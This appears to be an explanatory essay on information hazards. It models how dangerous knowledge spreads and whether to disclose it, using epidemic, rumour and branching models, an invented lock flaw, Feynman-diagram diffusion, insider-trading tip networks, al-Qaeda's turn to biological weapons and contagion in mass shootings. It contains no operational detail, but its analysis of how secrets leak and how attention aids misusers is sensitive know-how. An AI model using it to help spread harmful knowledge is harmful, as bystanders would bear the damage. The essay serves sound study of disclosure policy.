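# Modelling how dangerous knowledge spreads and when to disclose it

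## What information hazards are and what a model of them must answer

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Information Hazards* (2011), and researchers in biosecurity and artificial intelligence have since adopted it. Bostrom deliberately excludes harm from false information, as when a patient takes a carcinogenic drug because someone has told her it is safe. He also excludes commands. A dictator's order to invade causes harm, but that harm has little to do with anyone learning a dangerous fact.

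The definition requires only a risk of harm, so information can qualify even if no harm ever follows. In a guide to the term, the research group Convergence Analysis says that publishing a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology is an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Where nobody can point to a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers the weaker label "potential information hazard", because "information hazard" would otherwise cover all of biology.

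Bostrom catalogues the ways in which true information can hurt people, but he does not try to settle how common or serious these harms are, or whether they outweigh the benefits. He thinks the best response in many cases is to disregard the hazard, because ignorance has its own dangers and societies probably invest too little in finding things out. Whether information counts as a hazard also depends on whose interests are at stake. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is a hazard to the criminal but benefits most other people. So calling a finding an information hazard is not enough reason to suppress it. That decision requires an estimate of who will learn what, when, and what they will do with it.

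### Who comes to harm

Some information harms the person who learns it. When Bostrom's father had to miss a televised football match, he would avoid the news so that he could enjoy the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the game, always dropped hints. In a graver example, a dying mother's son has been killed in a distant war, and she dies in peace if the letter reporting his death arrives late. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which applies Bostrom's definition to AI systems that generate text, mentions the distress that a medical diagnosis can cause a patient.

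Other information lets the people who learn it harm others. For example, a burglar who knows when a family will be away can use that to rob them, and loses nothing by knowing it. Weapons designs are an extreme case.

This difference changes how containment works. People who would suffer from a spoiler help contain it by looking away, and their friends hide the ending behind a warning. With enabled harm, the people from whom a holder (anyone who has the information and can decide whether to pass it on) most wants to keep the information are often the ones searching for it. Because of this contrast, *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* argues that "infohazard" should apply only to things the hearer would rather not hear. It suggests "exfohazard" for knowledge that may benefit the average hearer but that society would prefer nobody had. Biosecurity researchers, including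 Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, use Bostrom's broader sense. Models of disclosure deal mostly with enabled harm, because there one person's decision to speak changes what strangers can do.

The two categories do not cover everything. Bostrom describes a health insurance market in which buyers learn their own genetic risks and the law stops insurers from seeing the results. High-risk buyers take out more cover, premiums rise, low-risk buyers leave, and in the extreme case the market collapses. No one in this market intends harm, so a model built around malicious actors would miss it. The remedy may be to spread the information further or to fund health care publicly.

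### Six ways in which information passes

Bostrom sorts information hazards by their effects, as in the examples so far, and by six modes of transfer, which differ in what passes from one person to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A well-prepared developer needed only the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb to start work, and every other government learned from the first successful explosion that the effort could pay off. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright, was a rather dull book by Bostrom's account, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

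The remaining modes are easier to overlook. In a template hazard, people copy an example, often without noticing. A competitor may imitate how a successful firm organises its work even though nobody at the firm wrote it down. A signalling hazard arises when an act or a choice of subject reveals something about the person behind it. Serious academics may fear for their reputations and avoid a topic that attracts crackpots, which leaves an important question unstudied. An evocation hazard comes from how something is described, since a vivid description can stir feelings that a dry one would not. Bostrom's example of a recovering alcoholic who reads a loving account of a great wine shows this mechanism well, though he classes it under temptation.

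Data, ideas and attention matter most to a modeller because they spread differently and a holder has different ways to contain each. Detailed data has to be stored somewhere and copied to spread, so its holder can restrict access to it. In 2013, scientists reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin but, as Lewis and colleagues recount, withheld the genetic sequence. Anyone else who wanted the sequence had to get it from a laboratory that had it or repeat the work.

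A bare idea is hard to contain because it fits into a sentence and survives careless retelling. Outsiders can sometimes infer it from the news that someone has succeeded, so containing it may mean concealing the success as well as the method. A reminder of something already public reveals no secret, but it can change how many people bother to look the information up. The holder can choose what to emphasise, but clumsy suppression tends to backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable. Historical evidence is needed to judge how much harm attention has caused.

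The same knowledge can also take forms that require very different amounts of skill to use. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) discusses what the security writer Bruce Schneier called "technique propagation". A telephone company can tolerate the loss if a few specialists know how to cheat a coin-operated telephone, but it has a serious problem if anyone can download a program that does it. A model that counted only "people who know" would not distinguish these two situations.

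Researchers already use these distinctions when they decide what to publish. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited bioscience training performed at or above expert level with the help of language models. The team described this result as an attention hazard because it shows that lack of expertise is now a weaker barrier to dangerous work. They published aggregate results without operational detail, which in Bostrom's terms meant accepting some attention hazard while keeping the data hazard small.

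### An invented lock flaw

Suppose that one group of researchers has found a flaw that lets outsiders open a widely installed electronic lock. Twenty other groups have the skill to find it. A thousand people would use it to break in if they could, and the maker could repair it. The case and its numbers are invented, and real numbers would be much harder to get. The group that found the flaw is the holder of the information. The thousand would-be intruders are misusers, and the maker and the building owners are defenders.

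People have long argued about whether to discuss the weaknesses of locks openly. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, published in 1853, acknowledges doubts about doing so but dismisses them because rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, read the quarrel as a clash of professional cultures. In computer security, publication usually prompts a repair that reaches users quickly, but the researcher conceded that the master-key flaw had no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys.

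Both disputes depend on facts. The 1853 argument holds only if the rogues already have the knowledge, and the 2003 dispute was largely about whether building owners could act on the news. A model should make such facts explicit and organize them.

Most information doesn't need to be modelled. *Information hazards*, a practical guide with the same title as Bostrom's paper, suggests a quick filter that checks first for potency and then for rarity. Potency is how many people the information could affect and how badly. Rarity is how few others have it or will soon have it. What someone ate for breakfast is not potent. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is potent but no longer rare, so controlling nuclear materials is a better use of effort than hiding the fact. The lock flaw is potent, and its rarity depends on what the twenty other groups are doing.

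Five questions remain for information that gets through the filter. Much of their content appears in Shevlane and Dafoe's list of the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

1. How far will the information travel? If the group tells one colleague, it has in effect told everyone whom that colleague will tell, and so on down the chain. The answer depends on how many new people each knower informs, and on whether any chain reaches the thousand misusers, who may also share what they learn among themselves.

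2. When will others find it anyway? The term for this is independent discovery: someone else finds the same thing without being told. With twenty other capable groups at work, one group's silence buys time, possibly not much of it. The harm that disclosure adds is the harm done before misusers would have known regardless. The same holds for its benefit, since the maker might come across the flaw unaided.

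3. Who can use it? Knowing about a weakness and being able to exploit it are different things. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, while a single person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Some of the thousand could make nothing of a technical paper about the lock, though many of them could run a finished tool.

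4. Do defenders gain more than misusers? That depends on whether a repair exists, how soon the maker can produce it, and how many doors it reaches. Software often updates itself over the internet. If the lock needs a new part, someone has to visit every door.

5. How will rivals and fellow holders react? A competitor may speed up its own work on hearing that someone else has succeeded. Bostrom describes a militarily superior country whose weapons research leaks to its enemies, so that it ends up fighting its own inventions. Fellow holders pose a different difficulty, because one group's restraint achieves little if another group publishes. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* notes that a single well-meaning scientist can release a hazard for good.

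How far the information spreads and when others discover the flaw independently determine how many misusers know about it and when they learn of it. Their abilities determine how many of them can act on it, and the repair determines how long they can do so. Reactions come last because they can change every earlier estimate.

### What such models can and cannot settle

In its crudest form, a model of the lock flaw is one multiplication:

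H = N × k × a × h × T

Here H is the expected harm, N the number of would-be misusers (1,000), k the share of them who learn of the flaw, a the share of that group who can use it, h the average harm per month from each person who can use it, and T the exposure time, the number of months in which misusers know of the flaw and nobody has repaired it. The formula assumes, among other things, that the misusers who learn of the flaw all do so at the same moment and that the maker repairs every lock at once.

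Even so, it shows why comparing options is easier than forecasting. Suppose the group compares silence with a public announcement. N and h are the same in both cases and drop out of the ratio, so the group can rank the options without knowing how many burglars there are or what an average burglary costs. Only k, a and T matter. If an announcement would bring the flaw to ten times as many misusers and leave their abilities unchanged, it does less harm than silence only if it cuts the exposure time to less than a tenth. Shevlane and Dafoe make the related point that the effects of disclosure, good or bad, grow in proportion to the potential harm.

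The other use of a model is to find which assumption the answer depends on. Two members of the group may argue about openness in general, then find that they differ only on how fast the maker would act. Discreetly asking about the maker's record will help them more than arguing further about principle. For this purpose, a model's structure may matter more than its numbers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that structural information is often more useful to share than particular values, because the values are more sensitive and carry over less well from one setting to another.

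The formula gives averages, so it cannot predict which of the thousand people will break in, or where or when. A burglary in the month after an announcement would not show that the announcement was a mistake, because silence might have led to more burglaries later. Rare and catastrophic hazards are harder to model because there may be no past cases against which to check k, a or T, and the inputs are then expert judgements expressed as numbers. Shevlane and Dafoe also limit their framework to deliberate misuse. They leave out careless use and the benefits of open research to science and the public, so a publication that increases misuse by their reckoning may still be worth making.

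## Modelling how knowledge passes from person to person

The share of misusers who learn of the lock flaw (k in the formula above) depends on chains of conversation that the holder cannot trace. Researchers took most of the mathematics for modelling these chains from epidemiology. Later models came from disagreements about how closely the spread of knowledge resembles the spread of disease.

### The epidemic analogy

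In the 1960s Goffman and Newill (1964), in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*, applied epidemic theory to the transmission of ideas. Three years later Goffman and Newill (1967), in *Communication and Epidemic Processes*, claimed that the theory fits any process in which information passes within a population, whether of people or of microorganisms. The standard version divides N people into three groups and follows their sizes:

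dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

In models of disease, S, I and R stand for susceptible, infected and recovered. For an idea, S is the number of people who have not heard it, I is the number who know it and still pass it on, and R is the number who know it but have stopped telling others. The rate β is the number of people a teller talks to about the idea each month, multiplied by the chance that a listener takes it in. Only a fraction S/N of those conversations are with someone who has not heard the idea. Tellers stop telling others at the rate γ, so 1/γ is the average time a person keeps passing the idea on.

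Dividing β by γ gives the reproduction number, the average number of new people each person who knows an idea passes it to while few others know it. Suppose each person who hears about the lock flaw tells someone new every ten months on average. The reproduction number is 0.8 if people lose interest in the subject after eight months and 1.2 if they stay interested for a year, even though they tell others at the same monthly rate in both cases.

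The number of tellers grows only while S/N is greater than γ/β, which means each teller recruits more than one successor. If the reproduction number, R₀, is below one, the idea dies out after reaching a small share of the population. If R₀ is above one, the idea can reach a large share, z, which solves z = 1 − e^(−R₀z). That share is 31 per cent when R₀ is 1.2 and 80 per cent when R₀ is 2.

Vaccination works by shrinking S until the growth condition fails, and it has no obvious equivalent for a secret. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, point out that people have no immune system that clears ideas, and that they usually seek out useful ideas, whereas they avoid infections. People also write ideas down, so an idea can outlive everyone who first held it. In the paper's equations, however, people who have taken up a competing idea slow the spread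 just as immune people would. A competing idea might help against a fashionable theory, but holding a different belief about locks does not stop anyone from learning that a particular lock can be opened.

### Why rumours stop

In the epidemic equations, people stop spreading a rumour after a while, regardless of whom they meet. In practice, they often stop because they keep meeting others who have already heard it. In *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall replied to Goffman and Newill that rumours can be modelled in several ways, and that even the qualitative results may differ from what the analogy with epidemics would suggest.

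Their own model has people who have not heard (ignorants), people who are spreading the rumour (spreaders) and people who have heard it and stopped (stiflers). Anyone who hears it starts to spread it. A spreader who meets a stifler becomes a stifler too, and when two spreaders meet, both of them stop. Let x be the fraction of ignorants, y the fraction of spreaders and c the rate at which people meet. Then:

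dx/dt = −cxy

dy/dt = cxy − cy(1 − x) = cy(2x − 1)

The number of spreaders rises until half the population has heard the rumour, then falls because a spreader's next listener probably knows it already. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and c, leaving dy/dx = 1/x − 2. If the rumour starts with almost nobody, the solution is y = 2(1 − x) + ln x. Spreading ends when y returns to zero, at x = 0.203. About 20 per cent of people therefore never hear the rumour, because the spreaders have made one another stop before reaching them.

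The meeting rate c has no effect on that figure. If people meet half as often, the rumour takes twice as long to spread but still reaches 80 per cent of them. In an epidemic, halving the contact rate can push the reproduction number below one and end the outbreak. Asking everyone to talk less might therefore contain knowledge of the lock flaw if people stop talking about it after a time anyway. If they stop only when they find that others already know, it would just delay the spread.

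Changing what makes people stop spreading the news has a larger effect. In *Limit Theorems for a General Stochastic Rumour Model*, Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010) let some people become stiflers as soon as they hear, because they aren't interested. People who kept quiet out of discretion would have the same effect. If half of all listeners keep the news to themselves, the equations above leave 42 per cent of people ignorant. If nine in ten do, 82 per cent remain ignorant, but the 18 per cent who hear are still a large share given how few people pass the news on. If spreaders instead give up only after two wasted conversations, 6 per cent never hear.

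Starting with more spreaders does not ensure that everyone hears the rumour either. *Rumours with General Initial Conditions* proves that even when nearly everyone is a spreader from the start, a fixed fraction of the few who have not heard the rumour never hear it, because the spreaders meet one another almost at once and stop telling it. In the equations above, that fraction is 37 per cent.

These results assume that anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, and that a rumour stops only because it is stale. These assumptions poorly describe the first weeks of a secret, when hardly anyone a confidant meets would know it, though they may describe talk at a locksmiths' conference after the flaw has become common gossip.

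### Ten people told in confidence

Both sets of equations describe smooth averages, which can mislead when only a few people know something. A branching process suits small numbers better. Each person who knows tells a random number of new people, each of those does the same, and the chain ends if nobody in a round tells anyone new. The calculation treats the branches as independent, which is reasonable while few people know.

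Say that the group with the lock flaw tells ten people in confidence, and that the reproduction number is 0.8. Those ten tell eight others on average, the eight tell 6.4, and so on:

10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50

On average, about 50 people outside the group end up knowing, five times as many as the group chose to tell. If the number of people each person tells follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events that happen at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the total is about 32, so neither 20 nor 100 would be surprising.

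At a reproduction number of 1.2 the sum has no limit, so the useful quantity is the chance, q, that a chain starting from one person dies out by luck. It dies out only if the chains from everyone that person tells also die out. If the number of people each person tells follows a Poisson distribution, then q = e^(1.2(q − 1)), and the solution below one is 0.69. Each of the ten therefore has a 31 per cent chance of starting a large spread. Containment requires all ten chains to die out, and the chance of that is 0.69 to the tenth power, or roughly 2 per cent.

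| Reproduction number | Average number who end up knowing, if ten people learn first | Chance that one person starts a large spread | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% | 86% |
| 1.2 | no limit | 31% | 98% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% | over 99% |

When the reproduction number is below one, a shorter list of confidants can reduce the total as much as greater discretion can. Telling five people instead of ten halves the total to 25, and so does lowering the reproduction number from 0.8 to 0.6. Above one, a shorter list only improves the chance that the chain dies out by luck. At a reproduction number of 1.2, that chance is 69 per cent if the group tells one person and 47 per cent if it tells two.

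The holder would have trouble telling from early signs whether each person who knows tells, on average, more or fewer than one new person. Counting the original ten, about 30 people know on average after three further rounds of telling if the rate is 0.8, and about 54 if it is 1.2. Nobody counts the people who know a secret, and random variation could easily hide the difference. After ten rounds the averages are 46 and about 320, but by then the information is already out.

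Talkativeness also varies more than a Poisson distribution allows. Perhaps most confidants tell nobody and a few tell everyone they meet. If the number of people each confidant tells follows a geometric distribution, which is more uneven, and the average is still 1.2, each of the ten has a 17 per cent chance of starting a large spread, and containment succeeds about 16 per cent of the time instead of 2. This unevenness helps the holder because more chains end with the first confidant, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on whether the holder leaves one or two particular people off the list.

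Branching models have some support from data on real messages. Iribarren and Moro (2011), in *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading*, tracked viral marketing campaigns that reached over 31,000 people. A branching model that allowed for how widely people's behaviour varied accounted for the spread below the tipping point. But advertisers want people to forward their messages, so the holder of a secret can learn little from these campaigns about whether its reproduction number is 0.8 or 1.2.

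### How Feynman diagrams spread

Bettencourt and colleagues studied the spread of Feynman diagrams, probably the best example of a real idea whose path historians know almost person by person. The diagrams are drawings of how particles interact. In the late 1940s the physicist Freeman Dyson, building on Richard Feynman's work, showed that they could organise calculations in quantum physics that had previously been very confusing. The historian David Kaiser, a member of Bettencourt's team, had used letters, lecture notes and interviews to trace who learned the method from whom.

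Bettencourt and colleagues counted the authors who used or discussed Feynman diagrams in the main American and Japanese physics journals from 1949 to 1954 and the main Soviet one from 1952 to 1959. They checked every page by hand because citations would have misled them. Early authors often cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and later ones used the diagrams without citing anyone.

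They fitted three main models to these curves. The first was the epidemic model above, with new physicists entering the field at a steady rate and people leaving it at a rate μ. The second (SEI) had no recovery but added an incubation period, during which a physicist has met the idea but is not yet using it. The third (SEIZ) also included sceptics, who compete with adopters for newcomers, and allowed further contact with adopters to shorten the incubation. One such sceptic was the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who blocked discussion of the diagrams in his seminar and told a student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions.

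| Model | Reproduction number, best fit: USA | Japan | USSR | Average error per data point, in authors: USA | Japan | USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 12.0 | 49.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| SEI | 37.7 | 150.1 | 53.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| SEIZ | 18.4 | 74.8 | 18.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

In the American fit, the SIR reproduction number of 12 comes from slow adoption over a long active period. β is 0.53 per year, so each adopter won a new one about every two years. The rates of stopping and leaving add up to 0.045 per year, so the average adopter stayed active for about 22 years, and 0.53 divided by 0.045 gives 12. Japan had a higher adoption rate, 1.99 per year, which fits its history, since a new theory group had begun circulating a newsletter in 1948 and a fast-growing university system moved young physicists around the country. Soviet physicists lost informal contact with Americans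 just before the diagrams appeared, and adopted them at a comparable pace only after long face-to-face visits resumed in 1955.

For dangerous knowledge, the slow rates matter more than the large totals. Someone who mentions a secret once every two years seems discreet but would still tell about a dozen people over a career. A reproduction number therefore means little without a stated period. The relevant period for the lock flaw ends when the maker has repaired the locks, but a method that no repair can neutralise may stay dangerous for as long as anyone remembers it.

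The numbers are less reliable than the ranking of the countries. Japan is highest in all three table rows, by a wide margin in two, but the American figure triples between the first model and the second. Even within the SIR model, the average over acceptable fits for the United States is 6.8, not 12. The search also needed limits on each rate, and the lowest exit rate allowed was 0.025 per year, which corresponds to a forty-year career. The best American fits of the two larger models are exactly at that limit. Six years of data cannot show how people behave over forty years, so part of the reproduction number comes from the modellers' assumption about career length.

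Bettencourt and colleagues prefer the model with sceptics because it fits best and includes effects they know from the history to have been real. The better fit is weak evidence on its own, since this model has twelve adjustable quantities while the others have seven each, and it fits the Soviet data no better than the model without sceptics. The historical evidence is more persuasive, because the researchers know of only one case in the three countries in which a few physicists learned the diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Practically everyone else dealt repeatedly with people who already used the diagrams.

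### When one contact is not enough

A physicist learning the diagrams needed repeated contact, possibly with the same teacher. Some things, however, spread only if a person hears of them from several different people. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call these complex contagions, and contrast them with simple contagions, for which one source is enough. A cold is a simple contagion. If one contact passes it on with probability P, then E contacts do so with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E, whether they are with one person or several. But when someone is deciding whether to join a risky protest, a tenth invitation from one friend may count for less than learning that a second friend is going.

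They suggest several reasons why people wait. A surprising story gains credibility when different people tell it. An act may become legitimate once friends have done it, or be worthwhile only once enough others take part. Excitement can also build in a crowd. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) makes a similar distinction, classing gossip and job advice as simple and behaviour that involves substantial sacrifice or risk as complex.

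The distinction changes which friendships matter. Sociologists had long held that news travels furthest through acquaintances, because an acquaintance links circles that otherwise have no contact. Centola and Macy imagined people in a ring, each tied to the two nearest people on each side. A single tie across the ring carries gossip to the far side. If people need two sources, the first person on the far side needs ties to two people who are already convinced. The second needs only one such tie, because the first convert is a neighbour and counts as the other source. The idea therefore needs three ties to the same part of the ring. In general, a contagion that requires *a* sources needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties to cross.

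They then simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each, and randomly replaced local ties with distant ones. For simple contagions, a small share of distant ties greatly sped up the spread. For contagions that required two sources, a few distant ties had no effect and a moderate number helped. Beyond a critical share, these contagions failed altogether because the random ties broke up the local clusters that supported them.

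Later work has weakened that result. If it were general, a risky practice would struggle to leave a tight circle of enthusiasts through their scattered acquaintances, which would reassure a holder. Centola and Macy's main simulations made adoption impossible below the threshold and certain above it. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, gave people some chance of adopting after a single source and a higher chance after several. Random networks then spread the behaviour as far as clustered ones or farther in most cases, because a few people who act on a single source are enough to start it somewhere new. Even under the conditions that most favoured clustering, clustered networks spread it farther by a 5 per cent margin in only 22 per cent of the parameter combinations. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) had already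 reached a similar conclusion with a small amount of randomness in adoption.

A bare fact about the lock spreads much like a simple contagion, because one believable person is enough to convince a listener that it opens. Much the same holds for data hazards such as a finished tool, which anyone can try on a door. But a would-be intruder who reads an unproven, anonymous boast may want to hear it confirmed before he risks arrest. A published demonstration removes that need, so researchers who prove the flaw is real may reduce the number of sources he needs from several to one. Breaking into buildings takes more effort and is more dangerous than learning how to do it, so it probably fits the complex model better, as copycat acts may.

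Most of the models above assume that people influence one another in pairs, but a group chat exposes everyone to everyone. The review *Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that pairwise models typically change gradually at the threshold and have one stable outcome, while models with group interactions often change abruptly and can have more than one stable outcome. *Neither graphs nor hypergraphs* (2026) describes a current debate over whether, and when, pairwise models can reproduce these group effects. For a fact that needs only one hearing, the figure of 50 people calculated above applies whichever kind of model is right. For a practice that needs a critical mass, small leaks may die out every time while a larger one may spread, so a run of harmless leaks is poor evidence that the next will be harmless.

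### Where the models go wrong

Researchers can rarely tell from an observed curve which process produced it. In *Emergent contagion complexity*, Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated 256 people in two loosely connected communities. Each exposure had an independent chance of infecting someone, as in a simple contagion, but members of one community were four times as easy to infect as members of the other. Fitting one rule to everybody produced the S-shaped curve that researchers usually take as a sign of peer reinforcement. This happened because people with many infected neighbours mostly lived in the susceptible community, so the number of infected neighbours was a proxy for susceptibility.

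This mistake would be serious for hazardous knowledge, because an analyst who saw such a curve among intruders might conclude that a single tip rarely does harm, when a single tip works well on the people most inclined to use it. In simulated data, Tang and colleagues could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether one rule or a mixture of rules better predicted the behaviour of people left out of the fit. Their method requires data on who is connected to whom, and nobody has yet identified the effect in records of a real spread. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) describes another test, based on correlation patterns within a single observed spread, which was also developed on model processes. To learn how a secret spreads, its holder would do better to ask people how they heard it than to fit another curve.

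Modellers can also easily confuse knowing a method with adopting it. The data on Feynman diagrams come from publications, so they miss anyone who understood the method but didn't use it. The physicist Julian Schwinger's students at Harvard learned something of the diagrams but made little use of them in their early work, while he developed his own technique. In the lock example, a reproduction number estimated from gossip would be far too high for the spread of burglary, because if 50 people know, there may be none who would break in, and even a willing intruder may lack the skill. An estimate based on burglaries would be far too low for the spread of the knowledge.

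The assumption of random mixing is a third weakness, because people pass secrets to those they trust. Insider trading cases offer some of the best evidence, since prosecutors have to reconstruct who told whom. Ahern (2015), in *Information Networks*, assembled 1,139 tips shared by 622 insiders, from cases filed between 2009 and 2013. The later published version, *Information networks* (Ahern, 2017), found that tips pass along strong ties of family, friendship and proximity, and travel an average of three links from a corporate executive to a professional investor. Of 461 pairs of tipper and recipient, 23 per cent were family members, 35 per cent friends and 35 per cent business associates. The data cover only people whom the authorities caught, and a tip between brothers may be easier to prove than one between strangers. Some networks also depend on go-betweens. Liberty Street Economics (2020),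 the New York Fed's research blog, describes a model in which a small core relays information to everyone at the edge.

Trust has mixed effects on the count of 50. The true total may be lower because friends share friends, so some conversations reach people who already know. Where the chain goes matters more. Suppose, using invented figures, that exactly 50 people know about the lock, that each has a 2 per cent chance of telling one of the thousand misusers, and that the reproduction number among misusers, who trade such things eagerly, is 1.5. Each time the knowledge crosses to a misuser, it then has a 58 per cent chance of starting a large spread, and the chance of at least one large spread is about 44 per cent. Such a spread would reach about 58 per cent of the thousand. So k could jump from almost nothing to more than half even if the reproduction number in the holder's own circle were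 below one.

Most of this analysis matters little once someone broadcasts the knowledge. If someone posts the flaw on a popular website, readers learn of it without knowing anyone who knows. In the epidemic equations, this adds a term for people who hear from outside, which increases the number of informed people even when the reproduction number is zero. Even if readers are discreet enough to keep the reproduction number at 0.8, each person reached directly leads on average to four more, so a post read by 1,000 people would inform about 5,000, as long as that remained a small part of the population.

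## Estimating the harm done by drawing attention

A popular post about the lock flaw can do damage even if the flaw has been in print for years. Suppose an old trade manual describes it. Any of the thousand would-be intruders could have read the manual, but most have never thought to look there, and the few who have may doubt that the trick works. A post that points them to it is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

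A mention can have this effect in several ways. It makes searching easier, since a person who knows that this model of lock has a weakness can find the manual in an evening, while someone who only wants to burgle offices may never come across it. It makes the act look feasible. It also shows that other people take the subject seriously, and a police warning does this better than a stranger's boast. In the formula for expected harm, k should therefore be the number of misusers who have the flaw in mind as something they might use, excluding those who could look it up but never will.

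Drawing attention to dangerous information can therefore do harm even when the information is already public. How much harm depends on how strongly people respond to the reminder. The usual evidence on this comes from the history of biological weapons.

### Al-Qaeda and the American warnings

Lewis and colleagues briefly describe the best-known case, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. The main evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. A journalist found the group's files on two computers he had bought in Kabul after the American invasion.

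René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Al-Zawahiri wrote of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly worrying aloud that they could be made from simple materials. He attached further references that he had found through a book he had been reading. The message shows that easier searching, apparent feasibility and an opponent's evident alarm all influenced him, and the programme began the next month.

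The message is good evidence that warnings influenced al-Zawahiri, but they cannot fully explain al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction, which began well before the warnings that people usually blame. Pita and Gunaratna note that al-Qaeda's structure had included a committee on such weapons since the early 1990s. Wesley (2005) reports in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* that the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994, and that nuclear weapons preoccupied it until 1999.

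Other explanations fit the turn to biology. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Wesley suggests the group was frustrated by the lack of progress in its nuclear effort. Historians also disagree on the date. Wesley puts the start of the biological programme at around 1999, but according to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, the group stepped up its chemical and biological work after it moved to Afghanistan in 1996. If that is right, some of the work preceded the most famous warning, in November 1997, when the American defence secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little of a biological agent could threaten Washington. Pita and Gunaratna call Cohen only a possible source of al-Zawahiri's remark.

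The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Lewis and colleagues. American warnings probably helped turn a group that already wanted weapons of mass destruction towards biological ones, or made it turn sooner. A modeller should attribute only that change to the warnings, not the whole programme. The programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain what he needed, so attention here produced interest but not much ability.

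### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

The evidence for the Japanese case is weaker. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues, citing the historian Seth Carus, write that Japan learned from this public repudiation that Western powers thought biological weapons useful, and was inspired to develop them. In the usual telling, the army doctor Shiro Ishii, who later ran the programme, reasoned that nobody would bother to ban a weapon that did not work.

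Ishii may well have drawn this natural inference, but Lewis and colleagues quote no Japanese document from the time, so their account contains no evidence comparable to al-Zawahiri's message. The programme took shape in the early 1930s, when the Japanese army was expanding into China and had other reasons to want new weapons. Even if the story is true, it does not show that the treaty was a mistake. Its drafters could not ban a weapon without naming it, and the ban may have restrained other countries.

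Both cases also suffer from selection bias. Historians who study the origins of weapons programmes sometimes find a warning among them, but nobody compiles the warnings that every potential misuser ignored. The two cases can therefore show that the hazard exists, but we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs.

### A model in which events breed events

Studies of imitation offer something closer to a rate. The equations for contagion described earlier follow people who know something, and researchers can rarely count those. A self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process, follows events instead and needs only their dates:

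λ(t) = μ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of events per day at time t, and μ is the background rate of events not caused by imitation. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. Each event raises the rate immediately, and the increase then fades exponentially. Each event directly triggers an average of α further events, after an average delay of 1/β.

The quantity α is a reproduction number for events. If it is 0.3, each background event leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, events, counting itself and all the imitations that follow from it. In the long run, 30 per cent of events are imitations.

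Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to American data in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015). They used a newspaper's list of incidents from 2006 to 2013 in which at least four people died, and a campaign group's lists of school shootings and of shootings with fewer deaths. They based the background rate on a running average of the data, so that a slow rise over the years would not be mistaken for contagion, and adjusted for day of the week and season where these mattered.

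| Type of event | Number | Further events triggered by each (95% interval) | Average delay in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass killings | 232 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.56) | 13.3 (4.6 to 58.6) |
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13.2 (4.3 to 46.8) |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 11.9 (3.2 to 89.5) |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 12.9 (5.4 to 53.3) |
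| Mass shootings with at most three deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) |

Towers and colleagues report significant contagion in every group except smaller shootings, which they suggest are too common to be sensational. The table gives little support to that explanation, because the estimate for smaller shootings is as high as the one for all mass killings and is not significant only because its interval is wider.

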